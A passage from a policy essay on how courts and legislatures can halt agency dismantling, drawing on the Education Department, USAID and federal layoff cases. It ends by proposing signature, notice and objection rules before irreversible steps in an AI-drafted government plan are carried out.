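In *McMahon Stay Application* (Sauer, 2025), the government argued that the injunction was itself doing irreparable harm, because the government would never get back the salaries of nearly 1,400 people it considered unnecessary. The government also objected to a judge supervising a department's internal affairs week by week. By the time of the injunction, the department had closed two of its three Washington buildings and was collecting employees' computers, and some of the staff might have found other jobs.

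Sauer was right that the government could not recover the salaries. The appeals court agreed but still refused to suspend the injunction. An irreparable loss can still be small, and Sotomayor, who accepted that the government would lose money, thought the harm to students was far greater. The government could also have let the employees work for their salaries. Instead, GAO found, it paid the department's civil rights staff for months while forbidding them to work.

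The objection to judicial supervision is stronger. An administration has only four years. If courts stop it for one or two of them, voters do not get the policy they chose, and a later ruling that the policy was lawful can't restore the lost time.

The argument about closed buildings is troubling. If each closure makes a halt harder to justify, a government that expects a lawsuit has a reason to close buildings as fast as possible. Judges could discourage this by giving little weight to costs that a government incurs after someone has sued. The Education lawsuit began two days after the department announced the layoffs, so the department knew the risk.

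### What was left to save

More than a year later, the layoffs case has involved a lot of argument about documents. Ten days after the Supreme Court's order, the California judge told the government to hand over its layoff plans, according to Law360's *American Federation Of Government Employees, AFL-CIO et al v. Trump et al*. In March 2026 she said that the Justice Department and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, had given "completely different" accounts, and in April she ruled that the government was trying to keep too many records of the FEMA cuts from the public, Law360 reported. NRDC, one of the plaintiffs, still lists the case as active on its page *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*.

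In the Education case, the challengers gave up their own injunction. They asked the First Circuit to return the case to the trial judge, who had said he would cancel the injunction, and the appeal ended on 15 September (*New York v. McMahon*, 2025). The department then moved much of its work elsewhere. According to the *Supplemental Complaint* (2026) that the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, filed in a separate lawsuit in August, the department made thirteen further agreements to transfer programmes and functions to other agencies. Brill's *Trump Administration Must Face NAACP, Unions' Ed. Dept. Suit* (2026) reports that in May a Maryland judge had allowed that lawsuit to continue.

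The Education Department still existed in November 2026, when *An Architect of the Ed. Dept.'s Dismantling Will Leave the Agency* (Klein, 2026) reported that one of the officials behind its dismantling was about to leave. *Education Department shutdown plans face a new hurdle* (Heckman, 2026) reported that Democrats in Congress had set out plans to stop the closure in September. They could still save the department in law, but they would also have to restore its functions and replace many of its staff.

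USAID, the foreign aid agency, was dismantled much faster. In March 2025 a federal judge found that this was probably unconstitutional, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. On 1 July, while lawsuits continued, the State Department took over what remained of the agency's work. By then most of USAID's programmes had ended, and nearly all of its staff had lost their jobs or were about to. A court could hardly restore the agency after that, though it could still award money to unpaid contractors.

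Some halts did hold. Twenty-one states sued over layoffs at three small agencies, which support labour mediation, museums and libraries, and minority-owned businesses. In November 2025 a judge ruled that the administration had exceeded its authority. An earlier ban on the layoffs stayed in force when the government dropped its appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *First Circuit Preserves Agency Layoff Freeze as Appeal Dismissed* (2025).

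A court ruling that comes late can undo very little of the harm. A judge eventually ruled that the government's personnel office had no authority to direct the mass firing of probationary employees. The remedies that the Washington State Attorney General's Office lists include correcting each person's file to show that they were not fired for poor performance. That will help people who are looking for work, but it does not restore the agencies they left.

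### Asking the legislature first

Prior approval by a legislature avoids this problem because the agency stays in place until the legislature decides. From the 1930s until 1984, Congress repeatedly gave presidents temporary authority to reorganise agencies, on condition that it saw each plan first. According to a Senate report cited in Jackson's dissent, presidents carried out 93 of 126 proposals and Congress rejected the other 33.

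Congress blocked about a quarter of the plans, which suggests that the check worked without making reform impossible. Presidents presumably withheld some plans they expected Congress to block, so the check may have been stronger than that share indicates. The last grant of authority expired in 1984, and Congress has since refused requests from presidents of both parties to renew it.

A legislature can also impose a pause. The law that ended the government shutdown on 12 November 2025 barred further federal layoffs until 30 January 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Reductions in Force*. Judge Susan Illston enforced it in December by ordering several agencies to withdraw layoff notices, the union AFGE reported. The question before her was much simpler than in the earlier case because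 Congress had specified exactly what was forbidden and until when.

In January, Illston let layoff notices at the State Department stand because they predated both the law and her order. She called it "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026). A pause with fixed dates is easy to enforce, but it doesn't protect people who received their notices before the period it covers, and it encourages a government to wait until it ends.

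Some members of parliament may have supported the coup, and a public debate about collecting weapons would warn the officers. The minister should therefore secure the weapons and the archive first, then ask parliament to approve only the irreversible steps.

### Sign-off rules for an AI-guided plan

An AI-written plan makes it easier for everyone involved to deny having decided anything, though officials can do this without AI too. In June 2026, states suing over $11 billion in cancelled public health grants complained in a *Joint Status Report* (2026) that the government would not reveal who had made the decision. If a model drafts a plan, a junior official forwards it, and software carries it out, it may be that no person made the decision.

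Each irreversible step should therefore need the signature of a named official who has the power to refuse. One signature for the whole plan is not enough, because the minister would then approve burning the archive along with collecting the pistols. Nor should anyone sign on the official's behalf, as DOGE staff did when they typed the acting chairman's name on the humanities letters.

The official should record the AI's reasons and her own separately, and hers should explain why no reversible alternative would do. If she writes only that "the model advised it", a judge has no reasoning to assess. An auditor outside the ministry should keep a copy of both records.

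Notice has to be long enough for someone to object. The Education injunction came 72 days after the department announced its layoffs. The AI's 30-day plan for the Directorate would have finished six weeks earlier than that. Ninety days, the period in the American education law, would have been just about enough. The notice should also describe the step in detail, so that challengers don't have to go to court to see the plans, as they did in the California layoffs case.

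Some people also need a clear right to object. Sauer argued that states, schools and unions had no right to challenge the Education layoffs in an ordinary court, and that employees had to take their complaints to a specialised board. To avoid months of argument over who may object, the law closing the Directorate could name them, such as prosecutors, victims, staff and the agencies that use its reports. For secret matters, the notice could go to a judge and a parliamentary committee in closed session.

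An objection should automatically stop the step until a judge rules, but the judge should have a deadline, perhaps two weeks. Without a deadline, anyone could block the reform by filing a weak complaint. Courts can work that quickly. In the stapler case, the trial judge issued a first short-term order the day after the distributor asked for it.

Judges mostly ask whether a step is lawful, so someone else should be able to halt a step that is lawful but unwise. An independent inspector could be allowed to delay any irreversible step once, for 30 days, without showing that it is unlawful. The inspector could decide using Posner's formula, with P as the chance that the step is a mistake. Allowing only one delay per step would prevent a cautious inspector from postponing the Directorate's closure indefinitely.

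If software carries out the step, the software should be unable to start until the notice period has ended and the official has signed. The judge and the inspector also need a way to stop it without going through the ministry, which may be slow to pass on an order it opposes.

This process would be far too slow for collecting weapons or suspending surveillance powers, but the minister can reverse those steps, so they don't require it. In the revised plan, it would apply to destroying any of the files and stripping the interception equipment. Neither is urgent once the archive is sealed and the system is under outside supervision.
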